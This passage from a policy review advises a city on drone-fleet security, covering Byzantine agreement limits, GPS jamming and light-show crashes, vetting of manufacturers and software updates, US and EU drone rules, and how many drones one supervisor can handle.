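A broken or captured drone may do something worse than report one wrong position. It may send different information to different members, so that half the swarm turns back while the other half flies on. A supplier may answer that the drones run an agreement protocol, in which they compare what they have heard and settle on one version. Computer scientists call such contradictory behaviour a Byzantine fault, and the limit on how much of it a group can tolerate dates from 1980. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that with unsigned messages a group can cope only if

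n ≥ 3f + 1

where n is the number of members and f the number of faulty ones. Twenty drones can tolerate six, because 3 × 6 + 1 is 19. A seventh would require a swarm of at least 22.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why a group of three cannot cope with even one faulty member. Suppose drone A has to tell drones B and C whether to go on or go home. B hears "go on" from A, but C tells B that A said "go home". B cannot tell whether A gave them different orders or C is misquoting A. B should follow A if C is faulty, but if A is faulty, B and C need to do the same thing.

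A fourth drone, D, resolves this. If only C misquotes A, B gets matching versions from A and D against C's one. If A is faulty, B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, so all three have the same three versions and reach the same decision by majority.

Signatures help because C can no longer misquote A without anyone noticing. Pease and colleagues found that 2f + 1 members are then enough, which would let 20 drones tolerate nine faulty ones. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that with unforgeable messages, the honest members can agree on what everyone said however many members are faulty. But if the swarm then decides by majority vote, the honest members must outnumber the faulty ones.

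These guarantees depend on conditions that the reviewer can check. Each drone needs its own key. If drones shared one, a single captured drone could pose as several members, and even the limit of six would no longer hold. The basic result also assumes that every message arrives. If the city cautiously counts drones that are out of contact as faulty, a swarm of 20 with four out of range can tolerate only two more. The protocol also uses radio capacity. If 20 drones each send their position to the other 19 individually, they send 380 messages, and relaying each message to the remaining 18 drones adds 6,840. Tolerating more than one faulty drone takes further rounds.

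Even a perfect agreement protocol would not have prevented the crashes in the simulations by Yao and colleagues. The drone with the false position sent it to all its neighbours, so they would have agreed on it and still steered wrongly. Agreement ensures that honest members hold the same version of each report, but it doesn't ensure that the report is true. If interference gives all 20 drones a wrong position, none of them is faulty in the sense of the formula, and they can all agree on a wrong answer.

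### When every drone has the same problem

In October 2018, 46 of the 100 drones in a light show fell into Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour. The South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* reports at least HK$1 million (about US$127,500) in damage. The head of the tourism board said the drones had technology to return them to their starting point, but the interference was so strong that many simply dropped. The founder of a local drone association said instead that the drones landed on the water when they detected an interruption, which would mean the failsafe worked as designed but was triggered over a harbour.

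The show is good evidence that one cause can bring down dozens of aircraft, but weaker evidence of who was responsible. The claim that the jamming was deliberate came mainly from the organisers. The newspaper's earlier article, *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, reported that an initial police investigation ruled out hacking.

Drones can also fail together without an attack. In autumn 2024, Hong Kong cancelled two more shows because solar activity had disturbed the upper atmosphere and degraded satellite reception over the harbour. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ10*, a written answer to a legislator, says that the operators had tested and rehearsed, including on the day, and that nobody can predict precisely when and where such disturbances will occur.

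The best-documented case is a show of 500 drones at Melbourne's Docklands in July 2023. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* attributes the failure to winds of more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 29 kilometres per hour. The drones could not hold position, collided, and left their permitted area, and 427 ended up in the water. Eight minutes before launch, every drone had shown an accurate satellite position. Investigators ruled out spoofing by comparing the positions on the ground station's screen with security camera footage.

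The aircraft in what the ATSB calls a swarm did not adjust to one another. Each flew its own timed route, as little as 1.5 metres from the next, and had no sensor for avoiding collisions. Faults still spread, because a drone blown out of place is an obstacle for its neighbours. Fifteen seconds after the first take-off, 45 drones reported errors, and within another 30 seconds 78 more were out of position.

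On 25 May 2026, 89 drones were lost at a show in Sydney. The operator, SkyMagic, which had also produced the Hong Kong show in 2018, said that an unforeseen change in the radio environment after take-off had reduced the accuracy of the drones' positions and triggered failsafe landings, according to 1News' *Drone show fail at Sydney light spectacular brings safety risk* (2026). No spectator was hurt. The ATSB (2026) is still investigating and expects to finish in the last quarter of 2026, so for now the only explanation is the operator's.

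Shared causes of failure deserve more of the reviewer's time than the reliability of each aircraft. For example, suppose every drone has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing its position on an outing. If these failures are independent, the chance that five or more of 20 drones fail on the same outing is about 1.5 in 100 billion. Now suppose that on one outing in 10,000, something disrupts satellite reception for the whole fleet. That makes a mass failure more than six million times as likely. Both rates are invented, but no realistic improvement in individual drones would make up for a difference that large.

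The city should therefore ask for a list of everything its drones have in common: satellite signals, weather, the phone network, the ground station, the software version and the failsafe settings. Some items are easy to overlook, such as the nearby stationary receiver that drones flown in shows use to correct their satellite positions. The correction improves accuracy from several metres to centimetres, but if someone enters the wrong location for the receiver, every drone will be off by the same amount.

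### Central or distributed control

With central control, one computer tracks all the drones, so it can keep their routes apart and compare their alarms. Yao and colleagues consider central algorithms less resilient because they have a single point of failure. A distributed swarm can keep operating when it loses the ground station, but each drone then depends on its neighbours' reports.

The Docklands incident shows the limits of central commands. About a minute and a half after starting the show, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position. The order reached every aircraft still connected but did little good, because they could not hold position in that wind. Less than a minute later, the ground station lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. Some were holding, others were trying to return, and others were landing where they were. The ATSB writes that calling them all home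 would probably have caused multiple collisions, because the drones could not detect one another.

The drones could not avoid each other without help from the ground. Giving them that ability would not have required distributed control, because a centrally controlled fleet can have it too. The ground station displayed the wind speed but had no alarm for it, and the pilot did not know it was shown. An automatic wind check before launch could have kept all 500 drones on the ground.

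Central planning, with independent collision avoidance on each drone, suits the city better. Its drones work far apart, so they gain little from steering by one another, and separate routes prevent one drone's false position from spreading to the others. The military fleet has a stronger case for distributed control because the enemy will try to cut its links. It can still limit the damage from a faulty drone by flying in several small groups that don't use each other's positions.

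### Drones that check one another

Drones can also use their neighbours to detect false positions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* that drones in sight of one another measure the distances between them and check them against the positions they report. If two drones report positions 40 metres apart but measure a distance of 32 metres, at least one position is wrong. If a third and a fourth drone also find a mismatch with the first, but not with each other, the first drone's position is probably the false one. Neighbours with trustworthy positions can then serve as reference points for calculating its true position.

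This addresses the weakness in agreement protocols, because a measured distance is evidence that doesn't come from the suspect drone's satellite receiver. But it can't detect an error that shifts every drone equally. If the stationary receiver at a show has the wrong location and shifts every drone by eight metres, the distances between them stay the same. The swarm still needs an outside reference, such as a known building that a camera can recognise.

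The checks also use energy, computing time and radio capacity. A fleet of 20 drones has 190 pairs to check, and a fleet of 500 has 124,750. If each drone checks only four neighbours, this falls to at most 80 and 2,000 measurements a round, but a drone with few neighbours gets less protection. Wang and colleagues let the drones check more widely when the mismatches suggest an attack and save energy at other times. In their simulation of 500 drones, this did better than three alternatives, including constant checking, on a combined measure of delay, energy use and risk of position error.

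That result concerns cost. The published comparison does not give the share of false positions the swarm caught or the number of false alarms, the figures a reviewer needs most. The simulated attack also moved one drone at about 12 metres per second, so within a second the error exceeded the largest offset that Yao and colleagues used. It is still unknown whether the method would catch a steady five-metre error. *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms* (Abima, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing trade-off between accuracy, computing load and delay, and a gap between detecting an attack and countering it. If drones fly ten metres apart, a two-second response may come too late.

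Cooperative detection works only if enough drones take part. Wang and colleagues warn of free riders, drones that benefit from the others' measurements but save their own battery or keep their data private. This should be a minor problem for the city, which owns all 20 drones and can require the same software on each. It becomes more serious if the police, the fire service and a private contractor fly their drones together, or if allied armies do. The contract could set a minimum number of measurements per drone, and the logs would record which drones had made them.

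Captured or compromised drones are harder to deal with, because they can contribute false measurements. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, 20% of the drones were such insiders. Their proposed defence gives drones small test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given point, and lowers the trust score of those that arrive late or in the wrong place. The score also depends on neighbours' past experience with the drone. But a headwind or an old battery could also delay an uncompromised drone, so the supplier should measure how often the test wrongly lowers such a drone's score.

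A faulty drone could also accuse an honest one. If at most six drones are faulty, any seven accusers must include at least one honest drone. However, a drone with only four neighbours in range can never have seven accusers. The swarm could act on fewer, but it would risk acting on a false accusation. It should then respond mildly, by ignoring the suspect's reported position and giving the suspect more room. The other drones still have to avoid the suspect using their own sensors, because it is still in the air.

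## Judging the manufacturer, the parts and the software updates

One manufacturer made all 20 of the city's drones, wrote their software, can replace it overnight, and may run the servers that hold their photographs. Keys and signatures keep outsiders out of the fleet but do little against the manufacturer, because the drones accept its software as genuine. The reviewer therefore has to judge the company and its suppliers as well as the aircraft.

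### What a manufacturer can do that an outsider cannot

An outsider has to break into the fleet, whereas the city gave the manufacturer its access when it bought the drones.

| What the manufacturer could do | How | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fleet's data | The drone or its app sends photographs, video or flight logs to the manufacturer's servers | What leaves the city's network during a normal week, and where it goes |
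| Change how the drones behave | A software update | Whether the city can refuse or delay an update |
| Ground the fleet | An update, or a server that each drone must contact before take-off | Whether the drones still fly after a month without any contact with the manufacturer |
| Stop supplying the city | No more batteries, spare parts or security fixes | How long the city's stock would last, and who else makes the parts |

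Flight data can be sensitive even without pictures. At 150 flights a day, the fleet produces nearly 55,000 flight logs a year, enough to map the power lines it inspects and the addresses the police visit. Logs are also easy to overlook in a network test because they are small. A 24-minute video at eight megabits per second takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, and a log of the same flight at one kilobyte per second about 1.4 megabytes. If only a few megabytes leave the network after each flight, the reviewer can rule out a full copy of the video but not the log or a few photographs.

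A battery shortage could also ground the fleet, though more slowly. If each battery lasts 300 flights, the city wears one out every two days, and a stock of 60 would last four months. In October 2024, China sanctioned Skydio, a leading US drone maker, and cut off its main battery supply. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone. Buying from a domestic manufacturer does not protect the city from such a shortage if a critical part comes from abroad.

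Most makers of connected equipment have these powers, wherever they are based, so having them does not prove misconduct. The reviewer should ask separately what the company can do, whether a government could force it to act, and whether anyone has caught it misusing its access.

The city can't change the laws that the manufacturer has to obey, but it can limit what the manufacturer can do by controlling updates and keeping data on the city's servers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so an honest Chinese company might be unable to refuse a request or tell its customers about it. If the company never receives the drones' photographs, it can't hand them over, but it could still send a harmful update, so controlling updates is at least as important as where the data is stored.

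A manufacturer's clean record is better evidence about some risks than others. Testers can watch for routine data collection, so years without a finding are reassuring. But sabotage might happen only once, during an international crisis, so good behaviour in peacetime is weak evidence that it won't happen.

### Why the United States listed foreign-made drones

On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment for sale in the United States, added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. The list names equipment the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) includes the determination behind the decision. A group of agencies convened by the White House made that determination, and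 the FCC concluded that the law required it to comply.

The agencies warned that foreign-made drones "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations". They argued that some governments can compel companies to provide live images and locations, or to change a drone's behaviour through a remote update. In one of their scenarios, a manufacturer disables the drones of US public safety agencies, which is a direct concern for the city.

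This argument rests on what a manufacturer could do and what it could be legally compelled to do. The determination cites earlier government guidance, World Cup security, the use of cheap drones in war, and smuggling by drug cartels. It cites no case in which a manufacturer misused its access and no test of a particular model. The war and smuggling examples concern what users do with drones, and they could do the same with American ones. The agencies may have classified evidence, but the city can't assess it.

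The agencies' other argument is that American companies should be able to build drones in wartime without foreign parts. DRONELIFE (2025), a trade publication, points out that this argument goes beyond concerns about surveillance or data theft. It applies equally to a drone from an allied country with excellent security. The listing is therefore weak evidence about the security of any one product, although the supply problem is real, as Skydio's customers discovered.

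The critical components include flight computers, radios, ground stations, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors, together with their software. The FCC (2026) explains in a fact sheet that the term covers only parts designed primarily for drones, so a general-purpose camera does not count.

The listing prevents new foreign models from getting the authorisation they need for import or sale. Models the FCC had already authorised can still be sold, and owners can keep flying the drones they have. If the city owns 20 authorised Chinese drones, it can keep using them and buy more of the same model, but it cannot buy that model's successor.

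For most companies, the ban depends on where the equipment is made, regardless of the owner's nationality. The exceptions are DJI, the world's largest drone maker, and Autel, both Chinese. A 2024 law names both companies, and the law firm Pillsbury explains that the ban covers their communications and video surveillance equipment even if they make it in the United States.

### Exemptions and later changes

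The FCC has revised the rules repeatedly since December 2025, so the reviewer needs to check the current list before any purchase.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 January | The FCC exempts drones and parts on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, and those that meet the Buy American standard, for about a year |
| 21 January | It allows foreign drones it has already authorised to keep receiving protective software updates |
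| 18 March | It announces the first conditional approvals for individual products |
| 8 May | It extends the permission for updates to at least 1 January 2029 |
| 15 June | It exempts toy drones |
| 17 July | It proposes to stop imports and sales of certain authorised products from named brands |
| 21 July | It extends the January exemptions to 1 January 2028 and proposes to stop imports and sales of authorised "military-grade" foreign drones |
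| 13 October | New restrictions on components take effect |

The two January exemptions have very different requirements. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), products on the Blue UAS list have passed checks of their hardware, software, supply chain and data privacy, including penetration tests, in which engineers try to break into them. The Buy American standard requires manufacture in the United States and more than 65% domestic content by cost, but no security test. A $10,000 drone could contain nearly $3,500 of foreign parts and still qualify, even if those parts were its radio and flight computer. The city should therefore treat a place on the Blue UAS list as some evidence of security, and Buy American status as evidence of domestic manufacture and content.

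Conditional approvals fall in between. The law firm Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* lists what an applicant must disclose, including its ownership, a detailed list of parts, the country of origin of all components, software and firmware, and any part with only one supplier. The city could ask every bidder for the same information. But an applicant for approval must also plan to move production to the United States. In July, the FCC (2026) removed the end date from these approvals, which now last as long as the company keeps to its plan and passes updated vetting. By then, 15 companies had approvals, including the American police technology company Flock Safety.

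The December determination treats remote updates as a possible means of attack, but under rules adopted two months earlier, the listing would also have blocked security fixes for foreign drones already in use. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) allows updates that reduce harm to consumers, including those that fix vulnerabilities or keep a drone compatible with new operating systems. This is sensible because an unpatched drone is exposed to anyone who knows the flaw, but it leaves owners to decide whether to trust each update.

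The toy exemption will not help the city. It covers drones under 150 grams with no camera, satellite navigation or network connection.

The July proposals would go further than the original listing by ending sales of products the FCC has already authorised. Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists seven brands whose drones and controllers the FCC regards as relabelled products of companies named in the 2024 law, and one more whose cameras and camera mounts the FCC believes DJI made. If the FCC is right, the name on a drone is not enough to identify its manufacturer, and the city should require suppliers to state in the contract who designed the hardware and who writes the software.

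The other proposal covers drones the FCC calls military-grade. Its definition includes any foreign drone with a thermal camera or a laser scanner, any docking station, and equipment designed for swarms. Cities need much of this equipment for ordinary work, such as thermal cameras for power lines and docks for emergency calls. Existing owners could keep using what they have. Comments on the two proposals closed on 31 August and 2 September. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reported in late October that more permanent rules for already authorised equipment were still pending.

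The October restrictions apply to parts. Wiley explains that the FCC will refuse to authorise a device, wherever it was made, if it contains a "logic-bearing" component from a company named on the list and that company could not get the same device authorised itself. The FCC has already used the rule to block two products containing chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The list names DJI, so the FCC should also refuse another company's drone if it contains a DJI processor. No central list covers all the companies whose parts trigger the rule, so a city that buys a drone without a complete parts list also takes on a legal risk.

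### The Pentagon's case against DJI

DJI is fighting a separate designation in court. In October 2022, the Pentagon put the company on a list of businesses it says support China's military. DJI sued two years later, and a federal judge ruled for the Pentagon in 2025.

On 14 August 2026, an appeals court sent part of the case back to the lower court. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the appeals court found that the unclassified record did not support the conclusion that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The government had given "no publicly stated rationale" for that conclusion. The lower court may now examine the classified record to decide whether it supports the designation.

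The court rejected DJI's other claims, which were that the government had denied it due process, that the government had failed to explain why it treated similar companies differently, and that the unclassified record contained no evidence of state assistance through China's military-industrial planning. *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes DJI calling the ruling "a significant step toward correcting an unjustified designation". The designation could still be corrected, but DJI stays on the list while the judge examines the classified evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

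The designation prevents the Pentagon from contracting with DJI, and a wider ban on buying its products through third parties takes effect in 2027. DJI says it has also lost business deals and contracts with other federal agencies.

The city cannot learn from the case whether a DJI drone sends photographs to China, because a company's military ties do not determine whether its cameras are secure. A victory for DJI would not automatically end the FCC's restrictions, because they rest on a different law and a different determination.

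### What security audits of DJI have found

Evidence about data security comes from product tests. In 2020, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI models for PrecisionHawk, an American drone services company, and found no evidence that the drones sent data to DJI, China or any other unexpected recipient. The same year, FTI Consulting reviewed the code behind Local Data Mode, a setting that cuts DJI's flight app off from the internet. FTI reported that with the setting on, the app sent no data to DJI or anyone else. DJI commissioned that review, which is a reason to treat the finding with caution but not to reject it.

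Also in 2020, the French security company Synacktiv examined DJI GO 4, a flight app for Android phones. It found that the app could update itself from DJI's servers without using Google's app store. DJI replied that forced updates prevented people from using altered apps to remove flight restrictions. Synacktiv's finding is compatible with those of Booz Allen Hamilton and FTI, which looked at what data the products sent rather than what DJI could install.

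Researchers from Bochum and Saarbrücken found 16 flaws, since fixed, in DJI drones. These are a different problem because they helped outside attackers. The number is hard to interpret without an equally thorough search of competing drones.

DJI has repeatedly asked for a review based on technical merit instead of country of origin, DRONELIFE reports. The trade site DroneDJ (2025) wrote in October that the United States had never presented public evidence that DJI's drones pose a security threat. In June 2024, DJI stopped letting US users copy their flight logs to its servers, which reduced the data it could receive.

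Together, the audits are fairly good evidence that the tested DJI products did not secretly send users' photographs to China. They are much weaker evidence about the city's fleet in 2026, because they covered particular models and software versions, and most were done six years ago. They also can't show what DJI would do under orders from its government. The city should therefore base its decision on how much control DJI would keep after the sale, rather than on what old audits found.

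### Banning by country or testing each product

A ban by country of origin is simple to apply and addresses the risk that a government could legally compel a manufacturer to cooperate, which no laboratory can test for. However, it treats every product from one country alike, so it can exclude a secure foreign drone and admit an insecure domestic one. Product testing finds actual flaws, but it takes longer, costs more, and covers only the version the testers received.

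Four requirements would make product testing more useful to the city.

A software inventory lists every component in the drone's software with its version. When someone discovers a flaw in a video library, the city can search the inventory and find the affected drones in minutes. An inventory does not show what the code does, and a careless supplier may leave something out. An independent laboratory can go further by inspecting the source code, building the software from it and comparing the result with what is installed on the drone. If the two match exactly, the drone is running the code the laboratory inspected.

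The drone must also reject any update without the manufacturer's valid signature, so an outsider can't install false software or an altered copy of a genuine update. It should reject old versions too, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one to bring back a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed.

Signing updates doesn't protect the city against the company that holds the signing key, or against a thief who steals it. The city can ask for drones that install an update only if both the manufacturer and the city have signed it. If the supplier can't offer this, the city should at least be able to turn off automatic updates and decide when to install each one.

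The city could then try every update on two drones for a week, in which they would make 105 flights. If a new fault appeared on one flight in 50, the city would have an 88% chance of seeing it before the other 18 drones received the update. For a fault on one flight in 1,000, the chance would be 10%. The trial would also miss a function written to stay inactive until a later date. A week's delay leaves the fleet exposed to whatever the update fixes, so for an urgent fix, a day's trial or grounding the affected drones may be better.

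The drones should also work without the manufacturer's cloud. The reviewer can test this by blocking all traffic to the manufacturer for a month while the fleet flies its normal routes from its docks. The city may lose remote technical support and automatic map updates, and it would have to run its own server. Some docks may not work at all without the cloud, and the city should find this out before it signs.

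Someone other than the manufacturer should inspect the product, and the city should be able to read the full report. The report should state which models and versions the inspectors examined, what access they had, who paid them, and what they did not examine. Few cities can afford this alone, but several that buy the same drone could share the cost. Inspectors should repeat the inspection after major updates.

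The two approaches work best together. Every drone should go through the same tests, and the manufacturer's legal position should determine how much control the city lets it keep. Where the law allows the purchase, a city could reasonably use a drone from a company that a hostile government can compel, if the company receives no data and can't install anything without the city's approval. The remaining risk is too high for the military fleet, because all these tests could miss a hidden function in a chip, and the supplier's government might have a strong reason to use it on the first day of a war.

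Both suppliers and operators need checking. Operators need their own security programmes, which depend on how much autonomy a regulator allows them.

### Whether domestic drones are safer, and what bans cost

There is little public evidence that American drones have fewer vulnerabilities than Chinese ones. The Pentagon says the products on its Blue UAS list have met the highest security standards, but its January determination gives no test results for individual models. The Pentagon's testing is a good reason to prefer a listed drone to an untested one, but it is not evidence about American drones in general, especially those that qualify through Buy American alone.

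Flaws in shared software are also the same wherever a drone is assembled. An American company that builds a drone on the open-source program PX4 and forgets to turn on message signing will sell an insecure drone. Buying domestically does reduce the risk that a foreign government will force the manufacturer to act against the city, but the city still has to test the drone.

How much a ban harms users depends on what alternatives exist. Xinhua puts DJI's share of the American commercial drone market at over half but names no source. DRONELIFE reports that DJI had held back some of its newest professional models from the United States even before the listing, because it expected tighter rules. American users therefore had fewer models to choose from before any formal ban.

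In its July proposal on military-grade drones, the FCC (2026) tentatively concluded that the economic effects would not be substantial. It argued that most individual drone operators fly for recreation and are unlikely to use such equipment, and that American production is stronger at the expensive end of the market. It also pointed to new investment, including Skydio's $3.5 billion commitment to expand US manufacturing.

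We can learn little from the share of recreational operators about what a fire department would pay for its next thermal drone, and the FCC has asked for more data on costs. A commitment to build factories does not guarantee that a replacement will be on sale within the 180 days the FCC proposed before sales must stop. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports almost unanimous opposition, with sheriffs and farmers among the critics, and says even Skydio would not fully endorse the proposal. People who respond to a consultation usually have something to lose, so the percentage does not measure public opinion. Skydio's reluctance is more informative because the company stands to gain from the ban.

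The city can estimate its replacement costs before the FCC decides. It should ask what a permitted replacement for each drone, dock and camera would cost, including new software and training, and how long delivery would take. If the docks work with only one manufacturer's drones, the city would have to replace both if it lost that supplier. A contract that requires standard data formats and a stock of spare parts would give the city more time to switch.

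### The European Union's approach

The European Union has no equivalent of the FCC's ban on new foreign-made drones. It relies mainly on the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law that sets security requirements for connected products wherever they were made. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to keep a software inventory, deliver updates securely and provide security fixes, usually for at least five years.

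This is closer to product testing than to a ban, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer's own claims. For most products, the company may assess its own compliance, and it does not have to publish its software inventory. The act also exempts products certified under EU aviation safety law, so a European reviewer has to check which rules cover a particular drone. A city that wants an independent inspection or a copy of the inventory still has to require it in the contract.

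In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would allow limits on high-risk suppliers from countries of concern in critical sectors. If the EU applied such limits to DJI, the disruption could be greater than in the United States. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* cites figures from the detection company Dedrone in which DJI made 83% of the drones detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025. The figure counts detections rather than sales and covers more than Europe, but a European city that depends on DJI should plan for a change of supplier before the law requires one.

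## Deciding how much autonomy to allow a civilian fleet

A city needs an aviation regulator's permission to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, even if it trusts the drones and their manufacturer. When granting permission, the regulator decides who is responsible for each flight, how many drones one person may supervise, how drones and other aircraft avoid each other, and what security the operator must maintain. The United States is rewriting its rules on all of these.

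### From waivers to a general rule

US rules require the operator of a small drone to keep it in sight. Anyone who wants to fly farther has to ask the FAA for a waiver and explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

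In August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace this case-by-case system. The FAA (2025) wants it to provide "a predictable and clear pathway" for routine flights at low altitude. Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations received the text on 10 July and still had it on 3 December. The FAA published the proposal almost 11 months after an earlier legal deadline, so the city should not plan its purchases around the December deadline.

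The final rule may also differ from the proposal. DroneXL (2025), a trade site, notes that the FAA dropped a major requirement from its Remote ID rule after public comments.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two levels of approval under the proposal. A permit would cover lower-risk work with limits on fleet size and weight, and the agency could issue it promptly. Heavier or faster drones and larger fleets would need a certificate. To get one, an operator would undergo a more thorough review and set up a training programme and a safety management system, a formal routine for finding and correcting hazards before they cause accidents.

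According to DRONELIFE, a permit would allow up to 25 drones for surveying or for public safety and other civic work, and up to 100 for package delivery. The city's 20 drones are within that limit, but each permit covers one type of work, so the city might need one for inspections and another for emergency calls. Permits also exclude the most densely populated areas, where many emergency calls come from, so the city would probably need a certificate. A certificate involves more paperwork, but a second set of experts would also examine the operation.

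Fleet size, weight and population density are reasonable measures of the harm a crash could do, but poor measures of how easily someone could cause one. If permits depended only on these measures, two fleets of 20 identical drones flying over the same area would qualify for the same permit, even if one had a separate key for each aircraft and the other had a single key that a former contractor still held.

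The drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Instead, the manufacturer would test them against standards written by industry and accepted by the FAA. This should make approval cheaper and faster, but the city would be relying on the manufacturer's tests unless it also ran its own.

### Responsibility without a pilot

Today, a remote pilot who has passed an FAA test is responsible for an ordinary commercial drone flight. The proposed Part 108 would shift most of that responsibility to the organisation. The FAA argues in the proposal, as quoted by DroneXL, that the drone industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, and that the pilot's role will continue to shrink.

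The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor, a manager with final authority over the safety and security of all its flights. A flight coordinator would watch the aircraft and intervene when necessary. The names are confusing because the flight coordinator does the job of the city's supervisor. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate, but a flight coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the aircraft model in the past 12 months.

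It is less clear whether every flight would need a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists both positions as requirements for certificate holders. DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. Under that reading, the FAA could accept a drone that nobody watches. Either way, the city can require a named person on duty for every flight of its own fleet.

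Under a requirement called simplified user interaction, the coordinator could change a drone's speed, height or heading with buttons or a touchscreen, but could not steer it with a joystick, pedals or a throttle. A city that expects its supervisor to take manual control in an emergency would have to change its procedures.

Operators objected strongly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises comments arguing that the requirement removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. The objection has some force. If a drone's obstacle sensor fails beside a pylon, a pilot watching the video may be able to steer it away when a command such as "climb ten metres" would not work.

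But manual control needs a fast, reliable link, and it is useless if interference cuts that link. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel six metres during the 600-millisecond delays that Sonaglio and colleagues measured on a congested network. Accepting only simpler commands could also improve security, because an intruder at the ground station would have fewer ways to misuse the drone. This works only if the flight computer itself rejects all other commands.

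### How many drones one person can supervise

The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per person. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), it would ban assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. DroneXL adds that one person could supervise several drones only if the manufacturer allowed it, and that the FAA would evaluate such plans case by case.

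The number of drones one person can supervise can differ greatly between normal and emergency conditions. Suppose each of the city's drones needs two minutes of its supervisor's attention every half hour, for example to confirm a landing site or check a warning. With all 20 in the air, that is 40 minutes of work every 30 minutes, a load of 133%, which is more than one person can handle. With ten drones, the load is 67%, which looks comfortable.

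Even then, some drones will have to wait, because their calls do not arrive in an orderly sequence. If calls come at random and each takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = *s* × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

Here *s* is the time each call takes and ρ is the load as a fraction. The table assumes that each call takes two minutes and that each drone makes one every half hour on average, even if an earlier call is still waiting.

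| Drones in the air | Supervisor's load | Average wait, random calls | Wait for the last drone if all call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 30 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20 | 133% | Keeps growing | 38 minutes |

Going from 10 drones to 14 adds 40% to the work but makes the average wait seven times as long. If a supplier reports only that a supervisor coped in a trial while busy 93% of the time, the fleet may be close to failure.

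The last column matters most for security. If interference disrupts satellite navigation across the city, all 20 drones may call the supervisor for help within seconds. The supervisor helps the first immediately, but the last waits 38 minutes while the supervisor helps the other 19. The average flight lasts 24 minutes, so that drone would have landed or crashed before the supervisor got to it. Adding a second supervisor would cut the longest wait to 18 minutes, still far too long.

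The city can turn the calculation around and ask how many drones one person could help in time. If a drone can wait safely for a time *T*, the limit is:

*N* ≤ 1 + *T*/*s*

The safe ratio of drones to supervisors depends more on the drones' failsafe than on the supervisor's skill. If each drone can hold its position for ten minutes, one supervisor can handle six simultaneous calls. If it can hold for only 30 seconds, as in the earlier example of a rural inspection, the limit is one. If it can land by itself on a surveyed rooftop, it can wait for hours, and the supervisor could deal with all 20 drones in turn.

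A human supervisor is thus not a sufficient safeguard for a fleet. One person can deal well with a single drone that reports an unusual problem and can wait a few minutes for help. But an attack can affect every drone at once and may require a faster response. A successfully spoofed drone may not report a problem at all, and even an attentive supervisor could miss the attack because the map would show the drone where it was supposed to be.

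People also find it hard to monitor automation that rarely fails. Aerospace America quotes Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer and pilot, who criticises systems that make people "sit there and wait for something to happen". Pritchett wants autonomous assistants that detect when they are reaching their limits and call for help. On most days, this would let the city's supervisor ignore drones that were working normally. But the supervisor could still receive many calls at once, because 20 identical assistants will tend to reach their limits at the same moment.

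The two minutes are an assumption, and research has not yet produced a figure to replace it. ASSURE (2021), a university research group that works for the FAA, ran extensive experiments on one person supervising several drones, but it used computer models of the supervisor to find out which factors to test later with real people. The city should time its own supervisors, including slow and inexperienced ones, and use the longer times as well as the average. The average alone may look harmless because it combines warnings that take ten seconds to dismiss with drones that take ten minutes to recover.

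The city should also base the ratio on the number of drones in the air. The fleet flies a total of 60 hours over a 12-hour day, so on average five drones are up and the supervisor's load is 33%. After a storm, however, the city might launch all 20 to look for damaged lines while the emergency calls come in. The software could block further launches when the supervisors on duty already have as many drones as they can handle.

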